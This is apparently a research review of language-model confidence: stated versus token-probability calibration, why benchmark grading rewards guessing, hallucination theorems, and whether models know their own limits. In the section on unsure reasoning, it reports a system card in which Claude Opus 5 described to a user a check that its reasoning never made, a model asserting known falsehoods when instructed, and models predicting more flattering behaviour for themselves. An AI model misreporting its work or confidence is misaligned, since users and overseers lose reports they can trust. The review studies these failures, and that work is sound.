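*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* shows that this bunching makes stated confidence a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. On 2,487 US medical exam questions, typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and all the models stated more than 80 whether they were right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high, but in every model they were significantly more likely to exceed 80% on correct answers than on wrong ones.

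That doesn't contradict Tian and colleagues, who mainly measured calibration. As with Models B and C, the better-calibrated measure can be less useful for finding errors.

Michael and colleagues were able to compare stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Stated confidence was slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities were generally higher. But these models had reasoned before answering, which put the token probabilities at a disadvantage.

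### Confidence in its own answers

Models state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this effect was at least as large as the one already described for P(True).

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and put each of the four options in turn in either the assistant's message or the user's. They then asked the model how confident it was that "your answer" or "the answer" was correct. On average, six open models rated their confidence in the assistant's answers 18 points higher when using percentages and 27 points higher when using a seven-phrase scale. With percentages, the difference was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed differences of 11 points with percentages and 22 with phrases.

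Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 135% to 243% for the user's answers, depending on how the researchers asked, and from 198% to 315% for the assistant's.

The direction of the effect is a little surprising, because chat models often agree too readily with their users, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own message as one it had good reason to give. This is reasonable in ordinary use, since a model tends to write answers to which it assigns high probability. But in this experiment the researchers had inserted the answers, and three quarters of them were wrong.

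They recommend showing a model its answer as if the user had written it, which cut the calibration error of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. This is easy to do, but the test may overstate its benefit. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence across the board would have improved calibration. In most comparisons, the researchers saw little separation between confidence in correct and incorrect answers, and they did not report AUROC. The method may therefore have roughly the same effect as subtracting 40 points did for Model A.

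The effect still appears when the options aren't listed. The average gap in stated percentages was then 10 points on grade-school mathematics, 8 on TruthfulQA and 17 on an open-ended version of MMLU.

### People and chatbots

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini (at first called Bard) on forecasts, a drawing game and factual questions. It also tested two Claude models on the factual questions. According to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary from the researchers' university, both people and models tended to be overconfident, but Claude Sonnet was less so than the other models.

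Results were more mixed for forecasts. People who predicted American football results expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%, so they were slightly underconfident. ChatGPT expected 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Bard expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. On nine Oscar categories, people expected 4.29 correct picks and made 3.65, while Gemini expected an average of 6.13 and made an average of 6.13.

The drawing game is the most informative part because players estimated their scores both before and after the same task. Each player guessed what hand-drawn sketches showed. After five practice sketches with feedback, players predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then played without feedback and estimated how many they had got right.

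| Player | Predicted before | Actually right | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (164) | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 (30 runs) | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (30 runs) | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

People, ChatGPT and Gemini were all overconfident before the game, but only the people's estimates became more accurate afterwards. Their average error fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. ChatGPT's estimates were more accurate than the people's before the game, with an average error of 1.47, but less accurate after it, at 3.67. Gemini identified an average of fewer than one of 20 sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.

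ChatGPT's confidence in each guess did help to distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76, close to the 0.79 for people. It evidently failed to combine those judgements into a sensible total. Cash and colleagues think that people benefit from the experience of struggling with a task, which a chatbot lacks. The own-response effect may also contribute, since a model that looks back over the game is judging 20 answers in its own messages, but nobody has tested this. The game took place in May and June 2024, so it illustrates this kind of failure but is weak evidence about current models.

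### Hard questions and reasoning models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, reading comprehension, logic puzzles and other questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on the easy science and reading questions but overconfident on the logic puzzles, which they solved 59% of the time.

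Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any bias towards overconfidence, because confidence that responds only weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. On average, models stated 34% for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

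The five models sold as reasoning models did much better on this test than the six chat models. The last column shows how many points overconfidence rises for each added point of difficulty. A value of 1 would mean that confidence does not change with difficulty.

| Models | Stated confidence | Actual probability | ECE | Multiples of 5% | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 61% of answers | 0.17 |
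| Chat | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 91% of answers | 0.73 |

Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed whether its guess had to be within 1 year or 20 years of the correct answer.

LifeEval is a fairly easy test of self-knowledge, because the model can see exactly what makes each question hard and may have seen the life tables in training. A good score shows that a model can estimate a probability about the world and write it down, but not that it can spot an error in its own reasoning. The two groups of models also differ in size and age, and the researchers prompted both to work step by step, so training in reasoning may not explain the difference in their scores.

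ffrench-Constant and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because they ran GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Some extra reasoning seems to help and more adds nothing, although a lower Brier score can also come from more correct answers.

Small open models that reason before answering still bunch their stated confidence at a few high values, the pattern Xiong and colleagues described. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and even their wrong answers mostly had one of a few high values.

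### The strongest models

The best closed models use more of the confidence scale. ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions of four kinds: physical puzzles, exact calculations, requests for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Opus 4.6 used the full range, was right more often when it stated higher confidence, and was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

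A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. Someone who is right 70.5% of the time and always states 70.5% confidence would score 0.208. By varying their confidence from question to question, the volunteer scored about half that. The same baseline for Gemini is 0.143, and its actual score was only about 28% lower. On this measure, the volunteer had a better sense of which answers were right, though one volunteer can't represent people in general.

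Newer models can look well calibrated on an easy task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 102 questions about charts shown as images.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
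| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | 13.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, but on these questions it was the least accurate model and nearly the most confident, so a good result on one type of question evidently doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The other five models made too few errors for the averages to show whether they were less confident when wrong.

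Sánchez also tested five of these models and GLM-5.3 on financial questions whose answers were scattered among many irrelevant documents. Their accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%, and Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

### Is the number only imitated text?

A model learns to write "I'm 90% sure" from text where people wrote such things. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has therefore learned how people express confidence, "not how often they are right when they do". Models' preference for multiples of 5 when they state their confidence supports this, since fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that Michael and colleagues collected were multiples of 5.

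A model's stated confidence predicts whether its answers are correct, so it isn't arbitrary. But imitation of people could partly explain this. People sound less sure about obscure subjects, and a model that copied them would state lower confidence on questions that are also harder for it.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, where they looked for the source of the model's stated confidence inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then a line break, then a request to rate its confidence. A model processes each token using only the text before it, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, changing those activations should have little effect on the rating.

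The researchers found the typical difference between activations for high and low confidence. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The same change one token later had no effect. When they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.

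They also blocked the flow of information between parts of the text. When the position that produces the rating could no longer draw directly on the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. When they cut that position off from the line break, the rating changed in about 21% of cases. Gemma therefore seems to form an assessment as it finishes an answer, store it and report it later if asked. The researchers accept that other routes contribute too, as the modest 21% figure suggests. They found broadly similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

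The stored assessment is also more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. However, stated confidence isn't necessarily a better predictor of correct answers. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability.

So the objection is probably only partly right. The round figures and the high starting point look like human habits, but the number also depends on something the model computes about the particular answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar view from experiments in which training seemed to improve how a model puts an existing signal into words. Evidence that models' decisions follow their confidence also suggests that the number carries some information.

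### When the reasoning is unsure and the answer is not

In all these studies, someone asked the model how sure it was. Users usually don't ask, so they have to judge its confidence from the tone of the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's pre-release tests, reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

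This finding comes from outside the card's "Overconfidence" section, which covers a narrow test. In that test, a teammate gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar program and asks for something similar. The model should read the documentation before running anything that might change the system. Opus 5 came close to the maximum score.

In the last phase of the model's reinforcement learning, its final answers were sometimes more confident than its written reasoning could support, mostly in mathematics. This was the clearest worrying pattern in a review of roughly 1.5 million episodes from that phase. Software based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarized the transcripts and looked for recurring behaviour. Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the notable claims.

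In one example, the model had to work out which cube a flat pattern would fold into. In its reasoning, it wrote that the usual answer to such puzzles is B and ended, "Hmm, without clearer net, I'll go with B." It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, although its reasoning contains no such check.

More rarely, the model's final answer differed from the one its reasoning had reached. When asked how likely some code was to compile, the model settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then answered 0.82. The difference is trivial, but it shows that even a stated probability can differ from the one the model reached in its reasoning.

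The method is simple because it compares two texts by the same model and needs no confidence score. It assumes that the written reasoning is a reasonably accurate record of what the model computed, which is not always true. The cube example is still valid, because the model described to the user an analysis that appears nowhere in its reasoning.

It is less clear how common this is in ordinary use. Anthropic gives no rate for the training episodes, and training may encourage the behaviour, because a lucky guess can earn the same reward as a justified answer. When the company monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, fewer than 0.01% of responses gave a seriously misleading account of how the model had reached its answer. But early users inside and outside the company complained of overconfident claims, often followed by retractions. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft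 of the card with internal records. According to its review, the draft understated measurements of this same pattern. The company then revised the text.

The cube puzzle shows a different failure from the ones in the confidence studies. Opus 5 had already expressed its doubt but left it out of the answer. Better calibration of stated percentages wouldn't necessarily fix that, because nobody had asked for a percentage, though Opus 5 might have given a low one if asked directly.

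## Do models hold back when they do not know the answer?

Language models often guess when they don't know the answer, though some abstain far more than others. A model that guesses wrong may still have had some sign that it didn't know. It may have answered anyway because most tests of language models, and some of their training, give no credit for "I don't know".

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement between repeated answers usually indicates low confidence, but a user who saw only one answer would have missed that sign.

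### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers.

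"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a programming patch either passes its tests or doesn't. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing some false statements. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

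The pressure to guess comes from developers, who prefer training methods that raise benchmark scores, and from reinforcement learning whenever its automatic checks give a wrong answer the same reward as no answer. Kalai and colleagues compare the result to a student who bluffs in an exam. They argue from incentives and report no experiment in which different grading made a model guess less. Developers also train models specifically to hallucinate less, so not all the incentives favor guessing.

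SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 benchmark of more than 4,000 short factual questions, counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. When OpenAI announced the hallucination paper in September 2025, it compared two of its smaller reasoning models on this benchmark. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

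### A price for wrong answers

Some exams for people take marks off for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models, with the rule written into each question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score from answering is then

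$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only if the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% it should abstain, because the average would be 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 9 points for 90%, and zero for a threshold of zero, which is the same as ordinary grading.

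The table applies three of these penalties to the SimpleQA results.

| Model | Right, when it answered | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 46% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

Subtracting a point for each error reverses the order of the two models and puts both below 0, the score of a model that always abstains. But nobody had told the models about a penalty, and they might have answered fewer questions if someone had.

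Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the threshold is hidden, a higher penalty for wrong answers favors models that abstain more often, so developers can reasonably object to whatever penalty is chosen. Stating the threshold lets the same model do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. They also want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because they doubt that a few specialized hallucination tests can outweigh the many popular tests that reward guessing.

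Stated thresholds would also test self-knowledge without asking the model for percentages. Kalai and colleagues call this kind of self-knowledge "behavioral calibration". Suppose a model answers the same questions once with a threshold of 50% and once with 75%. The questions it answers only at the lower threshold should be those it thinks it has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right. If 20% of its answers to those questions are right, it is overconfident, and if 95% are right, it is too cautious.

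### Where the falsehoods come from

Grading may explain why models still guess after post-training, but base models produce falsehoods before anyone rewards their answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed that some of these falsehoods follow from predicting text well.

Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read this can't work out whether it is true. The argument has three steps:

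1. Some true facts of this kind are missing from the training text. The share of the text's facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new fact from the same source would be one the model has never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in the text appear once, about 20% of new ones will be unfamiliar.
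2. A model whose probabilities match the source must therefore produce unfamiliar statements about 20% of the time.
3. The model can't tell which unfamiliar statements are true, and there are vastly more false ones. Nearly all the unfamiliar statements it produces will be false.

In the simplest version, with $n$ training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

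The last two terms are usually tiny. For a million documents, the final one is 0.007.

The 2025 paper extends this to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". For birthdays in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. With $N$ training examples, the bound becomes

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

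If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time when the number of examples, $N$, is 100 million. When $N$ is one million, the minimum is only about 8%, because the third term is much larger. The often-quoted claim that a model must hallucinate at least 20% of the time if 20% of facts appear once is an approximation for very large datasets.

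### Recognizing a falsehood and avoiding one

Kalai and colleagues also derive a more general bound, which covers errors other than those about arbitrary facts. They imagine a test that involves sorting true statements from false ones, where half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are random falsehoods. Any base model can be used to sort them by accepting only the statements to which it assigns a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of possible falsehoods.

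Each kind of sorting mistake implies that the model will also generate falsehoods. If the model accepts 10% of the falsehoods, each has a probability above $1/E$, so together they make up more than 10% of what it writes. Now suppose it rejects 10% of the true text. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output must also consist of statements it would reject. True statements can account for very little of that, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so most of it is false. Adding the two together gives

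$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting error rate} - \frac{\text{number of true statements}}{\text{number of falsehoods}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the sorting test.

A model may be bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones because the facts have no pattern, as with strangers' birthdays, or because it is poorly suited to the task. Reasoning before answering can fix the second problem but not the first. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. It receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D.

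### What the theorems leave avoidable

The theorems assume that the training text contains no errors and that the model faces the same mix of subjects it was trained on. Relaxing either assumption would probably lead to more falsehoods, so neither weakens the conclusion much. The assumption that the facts are arbitrary matters more. Kalai and Vempala also assume that unfamiliar statements are roughly equally likely to be true.

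They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear several times in its training text, or to make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. Titles of books and articles usually appear several times, because authors, publishers and indexes all list them, yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. These errors must have other causes, such as a model too small to store all of its training text, and better designs or a database of references might prevent them.

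Falsehoods about arbitrary facts are unavoidable only for a calibrated base model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would be a bad model of human text, since people seldom write that way. A base model abstains about as often as people do in its training text, but post-training can make it abstain more.

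In these theorems, a model is "calibrated" if its probabilities for statements match how often those statements occur in real text, and the 2025 paper requires this only at one probability level. The theorems don't show that language models are unaware of their ignorance. A base model that gives every date a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday represents its own ignorance perfectly, because each date is right one time in 365. But when software draws one of those dates and prints it, the result is almost certainly false. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no conflict between their theorem and the evidence that models can often detect their own hallucinations.

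### How often newer models abstain

Newer models don't always abstain more than the ones they replace. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, with Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1's net accuracy was slightly lower.

If net accuracy means right answers minus wrong ones, as the name suggests, the additional wrong answers slightly outnumbered the additional right ones. So Mythos 5.1 had a roughly even chance of being right on the extra questions it answered. Answering them raises its score under ordinary grading, which has no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point, answering them makes almost no difference, and with a penalty of 3, it lowers the score by about a point per extra question. Whether the newer model is better depends on how much harm a wrong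 answer does, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

One influential leaderboard now includes a test of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks that model first on the company's main index, which combines nine benchmarks, including a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in 2025, models gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one and scored zero for abstaining, so answering raised a model's expected score only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. Including this test partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request, though a developer can still gain more from the other eight benchmarks than it loses by guessing on this one.

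Developers also use complaints from users to study hallucination. The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single subsection, on cases that users had flagged. Such cases can show whether a new model repeats the kinds of mistakes users noticed, but they are a poor measure of how often it guesses in ordinary use, because users miss many wrong answers that look right.

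All these counts treat abstention as yes-or-no. A model can also express uncertainty by giving a less precise answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30", or by responding with a question. A benchmark that expects an exact date would probably mark "sometime in autumn" as wrong or as an abstention, though it may be true and useful.

### Unable to tell, or unwilling to say?

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may have failed to detect that it didn't know, or it may have detected this and guessed anyway. Abstention and error rates don't distinguish these cases. A high abstention rate also doesn't show that a model knows its limits, because a model could abstain on half of all questions at random.

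A more useful measure compares a model's accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer with its accuracy when it has to answer everything. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right when it must answer all of them, and answers only 50 when it is allowed to abstain. If 20 of those 50 answers are right, its accuracy is still 40%, so it abstained no better than at random. If 35 are right, its accuracy has risen to 70%, so it must have had some way to recognize the questions it would get wrong.

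The SimpleQA comparison suggests that GPT-5-thinking-mini had this ability. If it had abstained at random, it would have got about 46% right by answering every question, nearly twice o4-mini's score. More likely, the two models knew similar amounts and GPT-5-thinking-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Making it answer those questions would show whether this is true. o4-mini abstained so rarely that its results don't show whether it could have chosen well.

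Stating a penalty for wrong answers would help show why a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. If the model then abstains more and its remaining answers become more accurate, it could already distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones, and its earlier guesses came from a bias against abstaining. If it abstains more but the accuracy of its remaining answers stays the same, it probably has no useful signal of which answers are doubtful, or can't use that signal to decide when to abstain.

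Researchers can also look for unexpressed doubt in repeated samples, token probabilities, internal activations or written reasoning. Claude Opus 5's answer to the cube puzzle is a clear case of unwillingness, because the model had already expressed doubt in its reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low. A better sense of its own ignorance wouldn't have prevented those false assertions.

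Other errors look more like real inability. The confident wrong answers that Huang and colleagues collected usually reappeared on resampling, so neither the probabilities nor the repeated samples gave much sign of the error, although a probe might still detect it. A model that was 95% confident in such answers, and acted on that confidence, would keep giving them under any penalty below 19 points.

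## Can a model tell in advance what it will get right, and is this knowledge of itself?

With some training, a language model can predict fairly well which trivia questions it will get right, before it answers them. Most of this ability seems to come from knowledge of which questions are hard for language models in general, since other models can usually predict its success about as well. But in a recent test on factual questions, models had a small amount of information about their own success that other models lacked.

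### Training a model to predict its own success

By default, models don't estimate P(IK), their chance of answering a question correctly, so Kadavath and colleagues trained them to. They used a large set of trivia questions and took three steps:

1. Have the model answer each question 30 times at temperature 1, with ten solved examples in the prompt to keep the answers in the right format.
2. Turn the results into training examples. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones becomes 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".
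3. Add an extra output to the model that gives a single number, and train the whole model to predict the labels from the question.

If the new output gives the number $q$ for this question, the average loss over its 30 copies is

$$-\tfrac{20}{30}\ln q - \tfrac{10}{30}\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $q$ is 2/3, the share of right answers, so the model learns to predict how often it would be right. The researchers read the number at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer.

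A high P(IK) doesn't always mean knowledge in the everyday sense. In an example from the researcher Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time.

On trivia questions held back from training, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) separated the questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) was also very well calibrated on trivia, though often not on other kinds of task.

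P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training used only questions without supporting text. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Relevant articles raised P(IK) on average across the trivia questions, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

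Hints had a similar effect on grade-school mathematics problems, which were not in the training data either. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct solution. It was lower when the hint came from one of the model's own failed attempts, though still somewhat too high. A hint for a different problem lowered P(IK).

So P(IK) depends on more than the question's topic. But anyone would expect a model to do better when given the right article, so these results don't show that the model has any special knowledge of itself.

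### Is it only recognizing hard questions?

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a simulated predictor that was given only each question's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83, so an AUROC of 0.864 is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

A better test is whether a model predicts its own success better than another model does when both see the same question. Kadavath and colleagues tried an early version of this with two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design. The first had trained on four copies of a high-quality text collection, and the second on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to predict its own success, then looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model alone answered 650 questions correctly, and the second alone answered 826.

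| | Questions only the curated-text model got right | Questions only the web-text model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Curated-text model's average P(IK) | 46% | 41% |
| Web-text model's average P(IK) | 41% | 48% |

Each model's P(IK) was about 6 points higher on the questions it got right. But each had been trained on its own results, so it could just have learned that it was good at, say, sport and bad at opera. An outside observer with the same results could have learned that too.

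To check this, the researchers also trained each model on the other's results. The table gives the AUROC for all four combinations.

| Model making the predictions | Predicting the curated-text model | Predicting the web-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Curated-text model | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Web-text model | 0.863 | 0.872 |

The web-text model predicted its own success better than the curated-text model did, but the curated-text model had no such advantage in predicting its own. The web-text model may have been the better predictor overall. Suppose this adds $g$ to its AUROC whichever model's success it predicts, and that predicting its own success adds $s$ to either model's AUROC. Then the web-text model's advantage in predicting itself is $s + g$, which is about 0.026, and the curated-text model's is $s - g$, which is about 0, so $s$ and $g$ are both about 0.013. This is a rough calculation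 from one pair of models, but it suggests that any advantage from self-knowledge was small.

### Predictions by other models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with larger models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on MMLU.

When the predictors could see Llama's answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen was also more accurate on MMLU, scoring 83.5% to Llama's 78.3%. A model that can answer a question correctly can also check another model's answer to it, so this result doesn't show that Llama lacked self-knowledge. Any it had was less useful here than Qwen's better knowledge of the subjects.

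In the fairer comparison, where the models couldn't see the answers, Llama's predictions of its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions of Llama's success were right 78.2% of the time. The two models were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's success. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

The accuracy figures only weakly support this. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "right" would score about as well as either model did. If neither model could identify the questions Llama would miss, a tie between them is little evidence of which one knows Llama better.

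Their other experiments measured how much of the skill carries over between models. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, including its own, it predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when they trained it only on its own results. In another test, the predictor saw only the question and the chosen answer letter. Removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so the predictor needed very little information about which model it was judging. These predictors could see the answers, so much of their skill was probably ordinary subject knowledge.

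### Self-descriptions that fit any model

A model can also predict how often it will do something in a given kind of situation, rather than whether it will get a single question right. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without reasoning. Most of its nine evaluations measured behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, but one measured accuracy in different subjects.

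The researchers showed each model the exact test items and asked it to predict its own rates. They also asked it to predict the rates for "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the model's measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Source of the prediction | Average of nine evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
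|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured rates | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A model's predictions about itself were no better a guide to its behaviour than its predictions about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better guide, though this comparison is a little unfair because averaging cancels out some of the errors. In a direct comparison, a model's predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

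The result for accuracy is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because models mostly do badly in the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to a particular model, so even perfect self-knowledge would have added very little to predictions of accuracy.

The share was far higher, up to about 97%, on two evaluations of tool-using agents, where a model had much more to know about itself. Yet models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22, compared with 0.24 and 0.21 for the average of other models' predictions. The models saw only the opening situation, so they may also have failed because a long interaction is hard to foresee.

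The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Models that had seen the test items predicted harmful behaviour 9 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they also predicted higher accuracy for themselves.

### Questions on which models differ

If models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, a comparison across all questions can easily miss self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and another got wrong.

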